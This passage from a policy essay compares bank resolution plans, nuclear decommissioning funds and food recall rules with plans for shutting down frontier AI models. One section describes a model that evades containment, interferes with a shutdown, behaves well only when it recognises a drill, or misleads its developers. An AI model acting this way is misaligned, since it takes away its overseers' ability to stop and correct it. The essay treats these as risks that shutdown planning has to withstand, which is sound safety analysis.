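A failing bank needs its computer systems to carry out its resolution, but an AI developer may need the model it is trying to stop. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the engineering work behind a frontier model includes writing code, setting up infrastructure and overseeing the training run. If a model does some of that work, stopping it could also disable the tools that staff use to monitor other models or secure the weights.

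The bank regulators' method of mapping shared services applies well to AI developers. For each task in the shutdown, the developer would record whether the model performs it, who could take over, and when that person last did the job unaided. The map would need frequent updates, because within a year a model may be doing tasks that people do now. Anthropic reports that AI systems could reproduce about 20% of the results in one benchmark in 2024 and scored nearly perfectly on it fifteen months later.

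Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* offers a possible starting point. The company proposes to publish how much of its research AI performs, how well people can oversee and interrupt AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. A supervisor could use the first two figures together. If AI did more of the research each quarter while staff could interrupt a smaller share of its actions, the shutdown plan would be getting less reliable even if its text stayed the same.

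A model might also interfere with an attempt to stop it. The evidence is indirect, because the incidents of 2026 show models getting around containment but not resisting a shutdown order. However, a model that can find a gap in a network filter might find one in a shutdown mechanism. A model may recognise a test, so good behaviour in an announced drill would be weak evidence that it would comply with a real order to stop.

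AI developers have to plan for the possibility that the model itself will mislead them, whereas bank planners have to worry about being misled by managers but not by a payments system. This possibility strengthens the case for having an AI plan and rehearsing it. The plan's controls should work without the model's help, and the people who test them should rely on records that the model can't alter.

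### Rivals that fill the gap

Competitors usually make a bank's failure easier to handle. HSBC took over Silicon Valley Bank's British customers and UBS took over Credit Suisse, and customers of both banks kept their services. But if an AI developer pauses because its technology is dangerous, a competitor may defeat the purpose of the pause by taking its customers and continuing the same research.

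Amodei argued in September that declining to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers. Lifland concludes from similar facts that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate an international slowdown. He thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the US lead over China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind.

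Both arguments count against relying on a long pause by a single company. They apply much less to withdrawing a faulty model, since the fault may be peculiar to that model, or to stopping for a few weeks to repair a security system. Competitors may also take over customers more slowly than the argument assumes. Siddiqui reports that OpenAI had to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan in September 2026 because it was short of computing power.

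Competition could even help if companies copied each other's precautions. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and writes that other companies then became more interested in those practices. This is one executive's account of their own company, and it concerns practices cheap enough to copy. Companies might copy a tested shutdown plan but probably not a year without training.

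A plan for a long pause should therefore specify what rivals would have to do for the pause to continue. Without such a condition, the company would have to decide whether to continue while its customers were leaving and its investors were complaining.

### Too little experience and too little time

Bank regulators began with a lot of information. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had 15 to 20 people working full-time on each of the eight largest US banking groups. Mehta notes that regulators needed decades of reporting before they could measure how closely the largest banks were linked. AI developers may be linked through shared data, cloud providers, software tools and staff who move between them, but nobody yet collects the figures needed to find a common weakness.

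Lehman's bankruptcy also gave officials a long list of specific problems to solve. No frontier AI developer has yet closed, so anyone writing an AI plan would have to imagine most of the problems. Even long experience does not settle the rules. Mehta points out that US officials tightened their framework for designating systemically important financial companies in 2023, then proposed to reverse part of that change in 2026.

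The timetable would have to change as well. The largest US banks file living wills every two years, and the agencies take months to respond. Mehta measures AI capability cycles in weeks or quarters, so on the same schedule agencies would be commenting on models that the developer had already replaced. A short plan that developers revise before deploying each major model would suit AI better.

Inexperience is a good reason not to copy thousands of pages of bank requirements, most of which address problems that banks have had, but it is not a good reason to wait. Bank supervisors learned about weak forecasting tools and missing contacts from tests and from bank failures. AI supervisors would do better to learn from tests than from failures.

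### Does the comparison create false assurance?

Mehta anticipates the objection that, given all these limits, the whole exercise would mislead the public. The proposed scores are estimates based on other estimates, AI may move too fast for supervisors to use their judgement, and the US agency that Mehta would put in charge is currently disinclined to enforce anything.

Mehta answers that the scheme adopts the function of each banking rule but not its form, and that it includes pilot exercises to test the scores.

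This is a good answer to the complaint about estimates, provided that someone decides in advance what would count as failure. For instance, the scores predict that a model connected to many systems could do more damage than a similar one with few connections. If a series of simulated break-ins showed no such pattern, the supervisor should stop using the scores. The answer is weaker on the other two complaints, because an exercise can show that officials react too slowly but can't slow the technology down or make a reluctant agency act. Mehta also assumes that the major developers will comply, so the supervisor would learn little from the pilot about a company that hid its results.

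This criticism applies less to a shutdown plan than to a risk score, because a supervisor can watch part of the plan work. The remaining danger is that a successful drill on a small group of users will persuade people that the company could withdraw the model everywhere.

### Decommissioning funds and recall plans

Two other industries also have rules for stopping safely, and they have dealt more directly than banks with paying for a closure and removing a dangerous product.

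The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) makes the owner of a power reactor arrange the money for dismantling it in advance. According to the NRC's *Draft Supporting Statement for 10 CFR Part 50 Decommissioning*, the arrangement must exist before the plant begins operating. Under NRC's *§ 50.75 Reporting and recordkeeping for decommissioning planning*, an owner that sets money aside must keep it in an account separate from its own assets and outside its control. The rule also sets minimum amounts. For a pressurised-water reactor with a thermal power between 1,200 and 3,400 megawatts, the minimum is:

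millions of dollars = 75 + 0.0088 × thermal power in megawatts

A 2,500-megawatt reactor needs $97 million in January 1986 dollars, and the owner must adjust this amount every year for changes in the cost of labour, energy and waste burial.

A decommissioning fund fits the financial side of an AI wind-down better than bank resolution does. Bail-in makes investors absorb losses so that a bank can stay open, while a decommissioning fund pays for work that continues after income has stopped. Regulators could require a developer to set aside money for guarding its weights and supporting critical users before it releases a model above a certain size. The amount would be hard to set because no AI closure has yet provided cost data on which to base a formula.

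Reactor owners must report on their funds at least every two years, and eCFR's *§ 53.1060 Reporting and recordkeeping requirements* repeats this duty for reactors licensed under a separate set of rules. Two years would be too long between reports for an AI developer whose costs change every few months. The NRC also accepts a parent company's guarantee if the parent passes a financial test, but an AI developer and its parent could easily get into trouble together.

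Food recall plans are closer than bank plans to a plan for withdrawing a model, since a solvent company can find that it has sold a dangerous product. If a food has a hazard that requires preventive controls, eCFR's *§ 117.139 Recall plan* requires the company to write down how it would notify its direct customers, warn the public where appropriate, check that the recall has worked and dispose of the food. The company must also assign responsibility for each step.

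An AI developer could cover most of this in a few pages. Disposal might mean retraining the model or sealing its weights, and the check would be whether customers' software had stopped sending requests to the model. Article 93 lets the European Commission ask for a recall, but does not itself require the developer to assign these tasks in advance.

The food rule requires direct notice only to the company's immediate customers, so it has the same gap as many developers' customer records. A recall plan also does little to help people who depend on the product. Shoppers can usually buy a different food, but a hospital that loses its prescription checker needs a tested fallback. The banking work on critical functions is still the better guide to providing one.
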